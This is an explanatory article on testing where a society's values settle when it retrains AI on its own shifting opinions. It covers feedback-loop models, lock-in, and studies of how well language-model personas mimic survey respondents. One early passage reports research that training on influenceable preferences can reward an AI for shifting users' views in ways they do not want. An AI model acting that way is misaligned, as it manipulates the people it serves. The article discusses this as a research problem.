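# Testing where a society's values settle by rerunning simulated populations of language models

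## What is a value-equilibrium test, and why run it on simulated people?

A value-equilibrium test is a proposed experiment on the feedback between a society and the artificial intelligence (AI) it uses. Developers try to align AI systems with human values, which means training them to act on what people want and approve of. People who consult these systems may change their opinions, and developers then train later systems on the changed opinions. The society and its AI can settle into a value equilibrium, where the society's values and the AI aligned to them keep reproducing each other. To run the test, a researcher simulates the society with language models (the programs behind chatbots), reruns the simulation from different starting opinions, and records where the society settles each time.

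### A town and its adviser

In a hypothetical town, about 40% of the residents want animal farming to end and the rest want it to continue. A company trains an AI on the residents' opinions, and the residents begin to ask it about food, jobs and what people owe to animals. A year later the company surveys the town again and trains the next AI on the new answers.

Animal farming suits the example because the animals have no say. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about ethics, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms by 2025 at over 70 billion. It also points out that past movements against cruelty and discrimination made progress because the victims could protest and strike, which chickens cannot do. A survey of the town would not include the animals' objections, so an AI could not learn from them.

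Write *v* for the town's values, here simply the share of residents who want farming to end. Training turns *v* into an AI, *A(v)*. A year with that AI moves the town to new values, *S(v, A(v))*, where *S* covers everything that happens between two surveys: talks with the AI, talks with neighbours, and whatever residents learn elsewhere. One turn of the loop is then a map:

*F(v) = S(v, A(v))*

An equilibrium is a *v* that the map leaves unchanged, so *F(v) = v*. Individual residents may still change their minds, as long as the changes cancel out.

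Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomised experiment in which writing alongside an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. This is some evidence that the loop matters in practice. Yet alignment methods have mostly treated preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this assumption can lead developers to unintentionally reward a system for influencing users in ways those users may not want. *Performative Prediction* (2020) had earlier introduced the idea of looking for a point that retraining does not change. It applied the idea to forecasts that alter what they forecast, such as traffic predictions that send drivers down other roads.

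The number of equilibria the town has depends on *S*. Suppose that half of next year's opinion comes from the AI, which repeats the town's present opinions, and half from visits to farms, which on their own would leave 60% of residents opposed. Then *F(v) = 0.5v + 0.3*. A town that starts at 10% opposed moves to 35%, then 47.5%, then about 54%, and continues towards 60%. A town that starts at 90% falls towards 60% as well. This is the only equilibrium, and the town approaches it from any starting point.

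In a version of the town without farm visits, each resident asks the AI three times, receives each time a view drawn at random from the last survey, and adopts whichever view came up at least twice. The map becomes *F(v) = 3v² − 2v³*, which leaves only 0, one half and 1 unchanged. If 40% of residents want farming to end, support falls to about 35%, then 28%, then 20%, and eventually nobody does. If 60% want it to end, support rises by the same amounts until everybody does. An evenly split town would stay split, but a few residents changing sides would be enough to start it moving toward unanimity.

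An attractor is an end state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. With the farm visits, the town's only attractor is 60%. Without them, it has two attractors, 0 and 1. An even split is also an equilibrium, but the town doesn't move towards it from any other starting point. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here, everything below one half is in the basin of 0, and everything above it is in the basin of 1. A town with two basins shows path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on the starting point or on early chance events. If a slaughterhouse video circulates in the week of the first survey and moves opinion from 49% to 51%, the town eventually becomes unanimous at 1 instead of 0, even if everyone has forgotten the video by then.

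In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved that a more realistic loop has the same two regimes. In their model, a company shows users several outputs, users tend to pick the one closest to their tastes, and the company retrains the AI on the picks. Users' tastes also drift towards the average of what the AI produces. If the picks are the only training data, each possible output has its own equilibrium, in which the AI produces only that output and users want only that output. An output with a large enough initial lead takes over. If the company mixes in enough outside data at every round, there is a single equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. Because the company chooses the outside data, it influences where everyone's tastes end up.

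### Truth-tracking and self-reinforcing equilibria

An equilibrium is truth-tracking if a society reaches it because people respond to good reasons and evidence. It is self-reinforcing if it lasts only because the feedback sustaining it continues, whatever its merits. The town that visits farms may have reached a truth-tracking equilibrium, while the town that keeps polling opinions shaped by its earlier polls has reached a self-reinforcing one.

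The two can be hard to tell apart from inside. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains why. At a stable point, the data that people collect after deploying a model give them no reason to change it, even where a better model exists. The paper compares such points to echo chambers. A company that surveyed the unanimous town would find that its AI agreed perfectly with the residents.

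Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, explain precisely how a loop can cross from one kind to the other. In their model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements and reports an overall belief to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again each round. The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how far the AI trusts each of them, and how far each of them trusts the AI. All 15 simulated runs moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9, and every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1. For 100 people, trust above one tenth in both directions is enough to produce the false outcome. The model leaves out fact-checking and other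 forces that counteract lock-in, and Qiu and colleagues consider the balance between those forces and lock-in an open problem.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful. Hardt splits the outcome that an AI predicts into a part that the AI influences and a "stable signal" that it does not. For a video, the first might be the viewing time it gains from being recommended, and the second its quality. In the town, the farm visits are the stable signal. Hardt proves that repeated retraining, with a suitable penalty on large predictions, converges on the direction of the signal regardless of where it started, even when the AI's influence is much stronger than the signal. But a stable signal need not be a good reason. A permanent subsidy for pig farms would steer the town's opinion just as steadily as the facts about pigs, so agreement between runs would not by itself show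 that an equilibrium tracks the truth.

Someone who denies that there is a moral truth to track can instead ask whether people would still endorse the town's judgement in reflective equilibrium, meaning after they had thought through all their judgements and made them consistent with one another. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes an antirealist view that uses this standard.

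### One history, many reruns

A rerun repeats a simulated or experimental society from the same start or from a deliberately changed one. Biologists know the idea from a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, which *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes. Gould imagined returning life to an ancient sea and letting it evolve again to see whether the result would be the same. He reasoned that if every replay resembled the original, the original outcome was more or less inevitable, but he expected the replays to differ. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* recounts that the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity eventually brings to the ocean, which illustrates the idea of an attractor.

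Biologists can observe partial replays of evolution in nature. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that separate lineages of animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes. The outcome can be fairly predictable even though each mutation happens by chance.

People who study societies have much less evidence to work with, because societies trade with, conquer and copy one another. Forethought's essay notes that the Mormon Church prohibited polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it, so they did not come to agree with other Americans independently. The essay also suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, but nobody can check this. Experimenters can rerun small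 groups of volunteers for a few hours, but they cannot return a whole town's residents to last year's opinions and make them forget what they have heard since.

One substitute is to model people with equations. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and represented each person's values as a string of numbers. Neighbours, social conditions and the assistant all influence those numbers, and the assistant's influence is based on a running average of its user's past values. After a sudden change in conditions, people whose assistants had a weak influence adapted quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily, because people in this model use an assistant that agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

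The weakness of such a model is that its builders write *S* by hand. Nobody can work out from a pull of 0.1 or 0.5 whether a dairy farmer who reads that calves grieve will change her mind, or what she will say to her neighbour about it. Language models can at least generate what she says and how the neighbour replies. This is the main reason for running the test on simulated people, and Tomašev and colleagues present their equations as a low-compute forerunner of larger simulations with language-model agents. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) has already done reruns of this kind, with a simulated band of hunter-gatherers run 20 times across four settings. Selfish agents did badly throughout, while the moral type that did best changed with the setting.

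### How to build a simulated society

A simulated society is a population of language-model agents whose outputs affect one another over time. Often one model plays every resident in separate sessions. The residents differ in their personas, the descriptions of people given to the model so that it answers or acts as them. A persona might describe a 58-year-old dairy farmer who goes to church and distrusts activists. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a single word in a persona can fundamentally alter how an agent acts and plans.

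Each agent also needs a memory so that yesterday's argument with a neighbour can affect today's answer. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 recent studies, describes the usual design. The program stores what happens to an agent as text, picks out the most relevant, recent or important entries, and gives them to the model before the agent's next move. Another rule determines who meets whom. The town's residents might talk in random pairs, with their friends, or only through the AI.

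The researcher also has to set the sampling temperature. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely ones. Near zero, reruns from the same start are almost identical. At higher settings, word choice is more random, so reruns can diverge. Last, the researcher has to decide what to measure, such as the share of agents who answer yes when asked whether farming should end.

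Qiu and colleagues combined these parts in a simulation that resembles the town. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an expert authority, which read everyone's statements and broadcast a summary. The agents revised their statements according to how much trust in the authority the researchers had assigned them, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each statement between 0 and 1. On one topic, the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and had bunched tightly together after 200 rounds. Because the same model played both the public and the authority, one such run cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the model's own leanings.

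A silicon sample is a set of survey answers generated by a language model told to answer as particular people. It differs from a simulated society because its respondents never interact. A researcher could use one to estimate *v*, the town's opinion today, but it contains no *S*, so it can't show how that opinion would change. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. *ABSClaw* (2026) notes that over a long interaction, agents can keep describing themselves consistently while their behaviour drifts away from the persona. Taillandier and colleagues excluded studies of pure question-answering from their review because those studies lacked interaction.

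### What the test needs

A rerun has external validity if its result holds for the real population it is meant to describe. For that, three things have to be right. One is the starting values. If the simulated town is meant to start with 40% opposed to farming, then 40% of its agents must argue and answer like people who oppose it, and hold the mix of other beliefs that such people have. Stating a view in an agent's persona does not guarantee this. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents value profiles from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study, and in nearly half the cases the agents failed to express those values from the start.

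The interaction must be realistic too. Agents should be persuaded by the same arguments as people, and about as often. If simulated farmers give in to any polite objection, the town will reach a consensus that real farmers would not have joined. The test can also be contaminated if the model's training data includes the experiment being run, because agents may then reproduce the published result without influencing one another.

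The end points must also come from the society rather than the simulator. Every language model has a model prior, the preferences and expectations it brings from training. If the model is biased towards moderate reform of farming, towns that start at 10%, 40% and 90% may all drift to moderate reform, and a researcher could mistake the model's bias for the town's attractor. Taillandier and colleagues call this attractor collapse. They warn that the usual checks for an unstable simulation miss it because they detect errors that grow, while this error levels off.

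## How well do language models reproduce the answers of real survey respondents?

Researchers have mostly used silicon samples to check whether simulated people start with the same opinions as real people. In a silicon sample, a language model answers the same questionnaire as the real people, so researchers can compare the answers directly. This doesn't test whether the simulated people would keep their opinions in conversation.

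A silicon sample can match real respondents on averages, such as the share of residents who want animal farming to end. It can also match individuals, so that the agent playing a particular dairy farmer answers as she does, or match the combinations of views that real residents hold. Current models get many averages roughly right. They do less well on individuals unless the prompt contains a lot about each person, and they often combine views in ways that real people do not.

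### From a questionnaire to a silicon sample

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, followed a typical procedure. They started with 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey. For each person they took 14 facts, including age, religion, ethnicity, education, job and home language, and turned them into sentences beginning "You are". They told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that the year was 2020 and that a researcher had come to ask what it valued in life. They then gave it the survey questions, the permitted answers and an example of the required format. The model replied with a number for each question.

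Lam and colleagues generated 30 completed questionnaires for each person at a temperature of 1, for a total of 60,360. They counted how often each answer appeared and compared this distribution with that of the human answers. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt was about as accurate as asking a few questions at a time, and took 3 seconds per person instead of 20.

The term "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023). In *Out of One, Many*, they gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and found that the model's political answers followed patterns similar to the human ones. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models with the US public on 1,498 polling questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They found that models trained on human feedback came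 closest to wealthier, educated and liberal Americans, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that their simulated answers varied too little, shifted with the wording of the prompt, and gave misleading estimates of how one variable relates to another.

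Silicon samples can also change when a company updates its model, as Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. A researcher who reruns the town through the same commercial service six months later might therefore unknowingly start with a different population.

### Averages

In Singapore, simulated respondents' average answers differed from real respondents' by about 0.4 standard deviations across 27 questions on immigration and ethics, a moderate error by the usual conventions of survey research. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans rated divorce 4.1 on average, while the simulated ones rated it about 6.

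An error in the starting answers can grow during a value-equilibrium test. One question asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted political refugees, with 0 for disagreement and 2 for agreement. People mostly disagreed, averaging 0.5, while the simulated respondents averaged 1.3 or 1.8, depending on how Lam and colleagues asked. In the version of the town where residents adopt the majority view, the human and simulated populations would start in different basins of attraction and end up unanimous on opposite sides.

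Wang used the European Social Survey to examine where a model's averages come from. Wang gave two small open models personas based on 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, asked them 42 questions, and correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated averages rise and fall exactly with the real ones, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. When the personas for one of the models, Qwen 2.5, included only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation was -0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Adding income, politics, household and other details did not consistently improve it.

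The model seems to apply one general picture of a country to every simulated resident. Wang suggests that this picture reflects what people publicly say about the country more than what its residents report about themselves. It is also not very accurate. Averaging the real answers from a country's neighbours, without a language model, ranked the countries about as well as the model did and came much closer to the actual levels.

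The answer format mattered a great deal. Wang gave most scales as bare digits, and on many questions where a low number meant agreement, the model ranked the countries backwards. For the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was -0.82. Naming the ends of the scale in words corrected most of these reversals. A researcher who didn't check for them could start the simulated town with reversed opinions.

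A value-equilibrium test also depends on how people's average answers change when they hear an argument. The best evidence on this comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a survey experiment, different groups read different texts before answering the same question, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would after reading each text, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers.

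The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (0.85 in an earlier version of the study). GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. It also did well on experiments that weren't public before its training data ended, so its accuracy on those can't come from memorizing the results. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. On a second set of 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

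A researcher can correct for overestimation in a single experiment by shrinking every prediction. This is harder in a feedback loop, because the town's exaggerated reaction in one year becomes training data for the next year's AI.

Models also have more trouble predicting who will change their minds than predicting the average change. Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and, according to *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else. For example, an argument about animal suffering might persuade churchgoers but not other people. The town's future depends on such effects because they determine which residents switch sides and whom they then talk to.

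Simulated respondents that give realistic survey answers don't necessarily react realistically. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with 59,508 participants from 62 countries and three models, and found only a weak correlation between the two qualities in the same simulated answers. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predictions of treatment effects worse. So a researcher who has checked a simulated population's opinions against a survey still needs to check separately how its members respond to arguments.

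### Individuals

Language models given only demographic facts about a particular person predict that person's answers poorly. In Wang's main experiment, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was below 0.03 for both models. Naming the ends of the scale in words raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.08 on a smaller set of 22 questions. A simple regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21, so the personas contained information that the models did not use.

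A much longer description of each person helps. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life story and their views on society. To create each agent, Park and colleagues put one person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The agents took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the real people took it twice, two weeks apart.

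The agents gave the same answer as their human counterparts 69% of the time. The people repeated their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues divided 69% by 81% to get a score of 0.85. The often-quoted figure of 85% is this ratio, not the share of answers that the agents got right. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

The 2026 revision of the study also tested agents built from people's answers to other survey questions. These agents reached 82% of human consistency, compared with 83% for agents built from interviews, 86% for agents built from both, and 74% for agents built from demographics alone. A researcher who has already surveyed the town might therefore not need to interview everyone.

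Results are weaker outside standard surveys. In economic games played for money, the interview-based agents were not significantly more accurate than the demographic ones. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they worked and then asked agents to judge new AI products on their behalf. The overall spread of opinions looked right, but the agents did not reproduce the opinions of the individual workers they were based on.

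*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a 2024 Taiwanese survey of 1,206 people. Each model received a person's answers to 28 questions and predicted that person's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5, was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, was right 58% of the time after training on about 960 other respondents.

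Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. The models averaged 67% on which party would do most to improve welfare, and 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. Ku and colleagues explain the difference with the political scientist Philip Converse's idea of attitude constraint, the degree to which a person's views are connected. Party loyalty links many political views, so a model given someone's party can guess many of their other views.

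This explanation is plausible, but the results don't clearly support it. The party question had five possible answers and the independence question had eleven, so an exact match was less likely on independence. The models also scored only 30% on how much people liked the governing party, which is a highly partisan question but also used an eleven-point scale. Scale length can't fully explain the low scores either, because the random forest reached 56% on independence. The prompts also included the overall distribution of answers to each question, so the study provides little evidence about whether the models already knew Taiwanese opinion.

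### How attitudes go together

A silicon sample can match the real average on every question and still contain many simulated people whose combinations of answers no real respondent would give. Suppose the town's survey asks 100 residents whether animal farming should end and whether the town should ban fur.

| | Real residents | Silicon residents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 36 | 16 |
| End farming, but allow fur | 4 | 24 |
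| Ban fur, but keep farming | 4 | 24 |
| No to both | 56 | 36 |
| **Total for ending farming** | 40 | 40 |
| **Total for banning fur** | 40 | 40 |
| **Correlation between the two views** | 0.83 | 0 |

The simulated residents' answers match those of real residents exactly on each question taken separately, but they don't reproduce how answers to different questions are related. Nine out of ten real residents who want to ban fur also want farming to end, but among the simulated residents, views on fur don't predict views on farming.

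The difference can change where the town settles, even though both towns start with the same averages and follow the same rule of influence. Suppose that people take advice only from those who agree with them about fur, and that their views on fur stay fixed. Each year every resident asks three such people about farming and adopts the majority view. Among the real residents who want to ban fur, 90% start out against farming, and soon all are. Among the other 60, only 7% start out against farming, and soon none are. The real town ends up permanently divided, with 40% against farming. In the silicon town both groups start at 40%, below the tipping point of one half, so opposition to farming dies out.

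Links between attitudes also suggest which views would shift together. Many residents who oppose both farming and fur probably do so because they think animal suffering matters. If a neighbour comes to agree, both of her answers may change at once. A correlation doesn't prove that the two views share a reason, since they can be common in the same neighbourhood for unrelated reasons. But a simulation that starts with the wrong links will probably be wrong about both the residents' reasons and their allies.

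Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed a measure for this problem. They took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies. They grouped the human respondents by shared traits, such as women in their thirties, and had six language models generate 100 simulated respondents for each group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, so that later answers could depend on earlier ones.

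Kumagae and Kaneko then treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. For every human, they found the nearest simulated respondent and noted the distance. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which picks out the people whom the silicon sample represents badly without letting a few extreme cases decide the result. Finally, they divided by the same quantity for humans and their nearest human neighbours:

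*respondent coverage gap = d(human to simulated) / d(human to human)*

A value of 1 means that the silicon sample resembles the humans as closely as another human sample would. A higher value means that the silicon sample has no close counterpart for some kinds of people.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
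| Statistical model with correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models with every question's averages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The independent draws ignore links between attitudes. They pick a person's view on abortion without regard to whether that person believes in God. All six language models still did worse, partly because the independent draws used the real frequency of each answer, which the language models had to estimate. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected those frequencies, the language models did better than the independent draws. So the models contain some information about which views go together, but less than a table of pairwise correlations does. The statistical methods had access to the answers of the people they were meant to match, so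 they serve as benchmarks and could not be used for a town that nobody had surveyed.

The models failed in different ways. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B produced respondents clustered around typical people and left out unusual ones. Others, such as Qwen3.5-9B on the election survey, produced combinations of answers far from those of any human respondent. Larger samples helped little. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000 per group to reach 1.

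Stronger models and longer prompts helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were marginally better than the independent draws on the election survey, and showing a model all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap in every case. No setting matched the statistical model with pairwise correlations. The test covered only Americans and ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well models would do if they were given interview transcripts or trained on survey data.

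Kumagae and Kaneko also show that an existing check on correlations can miss the problem. The check gave the independent draws a score of 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 that two halves of the human sample scored against each other. The check only uses differences between demographic groups. It can detect that groups with more religious people also contain more opponents of abortion, but not whether the same people are religious and oppose abortion. Shuffling everyone's answers within each group therefore doesn't change the score.

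The Singapore study found a similar mismatch with a different method. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of attitudes was linked among real people and among simulated respondents. The two sets correlated at only 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for ethics, while resampling the human data gave correlations of almost exactly 1. Among the simulated respondents, the links between views on immigration were too weak on average, and those between moral views were too strong. When GPT-5.4 answered the whole questionnaire at once, its answers about casual sex and sex before marriage were more than twice as strongly linked as those of real Singaporeans.

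If simulated respondents' answers are too strongly correlated with each other, the model may be stereotyping. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, agents with only demographic personas gave answers that were very strongly correlated, as if one underlying type determined them all. Adding real survey answers to the personas made the agents more varied. Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models against seven social surveys in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. According to the summary in *MetaPersona* (2026), they found that the simulated data collapsed towards typical profiles and exaggerated the associations between variables.

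### Too little disagreement

Simulated respondents differ less in their opinions than real people do, a problem researchers call variance collapse. In Singapore, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average only 23% to 24% of the human figure. On eight of the 27 questions, every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer. All of them said that theft, bribery and political violence were never justifiable, although a minority of the real respondents were less strict. Opinions on homosexuality were an exception, with about two thirds of the human spread. If a simulated town starts out unanimous, it has no dissenters, so researchers could not learn from rerunning it whether dissenters would have persuaded the others.

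Ku and colleagues offer a partial defence of language models. In their Taiwanese data the models kept between 67% and 85% of the human spread, and the random forest kept 72%. They argue that any method that predicts people from limited information will lean towards the average. This is true when the method gives its best guess for each person. If 70% of dairy farmers oppose a fur ban, the best guess for every farmer is "oppose", and the simulated sample contains no supporters. But a model could instead answer "oppose" 70% of the time and "support" the rest, which would preserve the disagreement. Lam and colleagues drew 30 answers per person and the spread still collapsed, so the defence does not explain their result.

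Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but mostly by adding noise. Wang found that 95% of the variation among simulated people in the same country was random from one run to the next. When Kumagae and Kaneko raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, the coverage gap barely changed, but more of the simulated respondents were unlike any human.

Too little disagreement can also make a population look too easy to persuade. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and their agents. Four of the five effects appeared among the participants, and the same four appeared among the agents. But one effect was 0.33 standard deviations among the participants and 2.97 among the agents. Researchers calculate these sizes by dividing the change in the average answer by the spread of the answers, so a population with too narrow a spread will show too large an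 effect even if its average moves by the right amount. Once agents start influencing one another, errors in the starting spread may grow.

Identity flattening is the same problem within a social group. The differences between members disappear from the models' answers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) documented this for models prompted with a demographic identity. They also found that the answers could resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. In the town, every simulated dairy farmer might defend farming in the same words, and the simulation would leave out the farmer with private doubts who could have persuaded the others.

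The problem is worse for some groups than for others. Lam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that silicon samples of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Park and colleagues' agents built from interviews had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than their agents built from demographic data, so at least some of the flattening comes from giving the model too little information about each person.

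### Western defaults

When a persona doesn't specify something, the model falls back on its prior, which several studies have found leans towards Western values. Tao and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang, compared five GPT models with data from 107 countries and territories and found that the models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the models to answer as someone from a given country improved the match for most countries but did not remove the errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for Western and English-speaking countries when models predicted individuals' well-being.

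The Singapore results only partly fit this pattern. GPT-5.4's answers were more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than those of real Singaporeans and more positive about immigration, as one would expect from a liberal Western bias. But they were also stricter about suicide, benefit fraud and fare evasion. This strictness looks more like a general tendency to avoid approving of wrongdoing or harm, perhaps from safety training, than the opinions of any particular country.

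Other evidence suggests the bias varies by model. In Taiwan, Qwen3.5, which has strong Chinese-language abilities, was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than Google's Gemma 3, a model of the same size. Ku and colleagues also removed the training that makes each model refuse requests. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma 3, and did not change for Qwen3.5, so safety training does not seem to distort the answers in any simple way. Running the same town with models from different countries could show how much the choice of model matters.

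Some researchers think these problems are solvable. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues (2025) list five challenges they consider tractable, including stereotyped answers and bias against particular groups. They recommend improving prompts, for example with interviews, and adjusting models internally so that their answers vary as people's do. Xie and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training a model on data from the relevant field makes its simulated populations more realistic.

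## Do simulated people keep the values they are assigned once they start talking?

Besides answering a survey, agents in a simulated town have to express their assigned values when they start talking and keep them in later conversations unless they hear something that would change a real person's mind.

If many agents never express their assigned values, the town starts with the wrong mix of values. If they express those values at first but then lose them for no good reason, the mix starts out right but then changes in a way that it would not among real residents.

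### The World Values Survey simulation

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury tested both abilities with about 1,200 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona included details such as the respondent's age, country, religion, education and job. Ten of the respondent's survey answers placed the persona on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational values, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust and creativity. A persona could be at either end or in the middle of each scale, which gives nine possible profiles. Each agent was also randomly assigned a communication style that affected how persuasive it was and how receptive it was to other views.

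The agents talked in pairs about 15 topics, three for each of five occupational groups. Farm workers discussed limits on water use, for example, and retired people discussed the retirement age. Before each reply, an agent guessed its partner's values, rated the partner's argument, and considered whether to change its own values. It then wrote a reply of at most 30 words. After each conversation, a model summarised it and estimated its effect on each agent's values, and the agents received this summary in later conversations. The agents held about 4,000 conversations of roughly ten turns each, and each agent took part in about six.

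To measure the agents' values, Atif and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each agent's conversations and choose one of five labels on each scale, such as "strongly traditional" or "balanced". An agent counted as faithful if the labels for its first two conversations matched its assigned profile. Under a strict version of this rule, an agent assigned traditional values had to be labeled as leaning or strongly traditional. A lenient version also accepted "balanced". An agent counted as having drifted if the labels for its whole history differed from those for its first two conversations.

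| Model playing the agents | Faithful (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Under the strict rule, more than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start with every model, while only 2% to 7% drifted later. The low drift is not very reassuring, because an agent can be consistent without ever expressing the values it was assigned.

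Most of the agents that failed seemed to hold definite values other than the ones they were assigned. If their 30-word replies had been too short to reveal any values, the judge should have labeled them "balanced", but counting that label as a pass raised the pass rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

Agents with a persuasive style were most often unfaithful to their assigned values, with odds three to five times those of agents with the comparison style. Atif and colleagues suspect that telling a model to persuade makes it choose whatever argument sounds most effective, at the expense of the persona's values. This would be a serious problem in the simulated town, because persuasive residents are the most likely to change their neighbours' minds.

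### Moderates disappear

The errors also changed the mix of values in the population. About 20% of the personas started in the middle of both scales, but by the end the judge placed 13% of GPT-4o's agents there, 8% of Gemini's and 7% of Gemma's. The share with both traditional and survival values grew from 10% to 18% for GPT-4o, 37% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Several rare profiles, including the combination of secular and survival values, also became more common, so the population did not simply converge on one type.

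Agents assigned a position in the middle of a scale were the most likely to depart from it. Their odds of doing so were 7 to 29 times those of agents assigned survival values, depending on the model. The scoring may explain part of this difference. If only "balanced" counts as a match for a moderate, a moderate has one acceptable label out of five, while an agent at the end of a scale has two or three.

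The choice of topics may explain part of the shift towards survival values. Many topics were about livelihoods, such as unemployment benefits and crop prices, and almost anyone discussing unemployment benefits will mention economic security.

Atif and colleagues then removed the demographic details from 82 personas and kept only the assigned values. Strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Drift rose slightly, to between 4% and 9%. Agents still moved from moderate to survival values in all three models, although GPT-4o no longer lost its double moderates. A model seems to sometimes follow what it associates with a person's country or religion instead of the values in the prompt.

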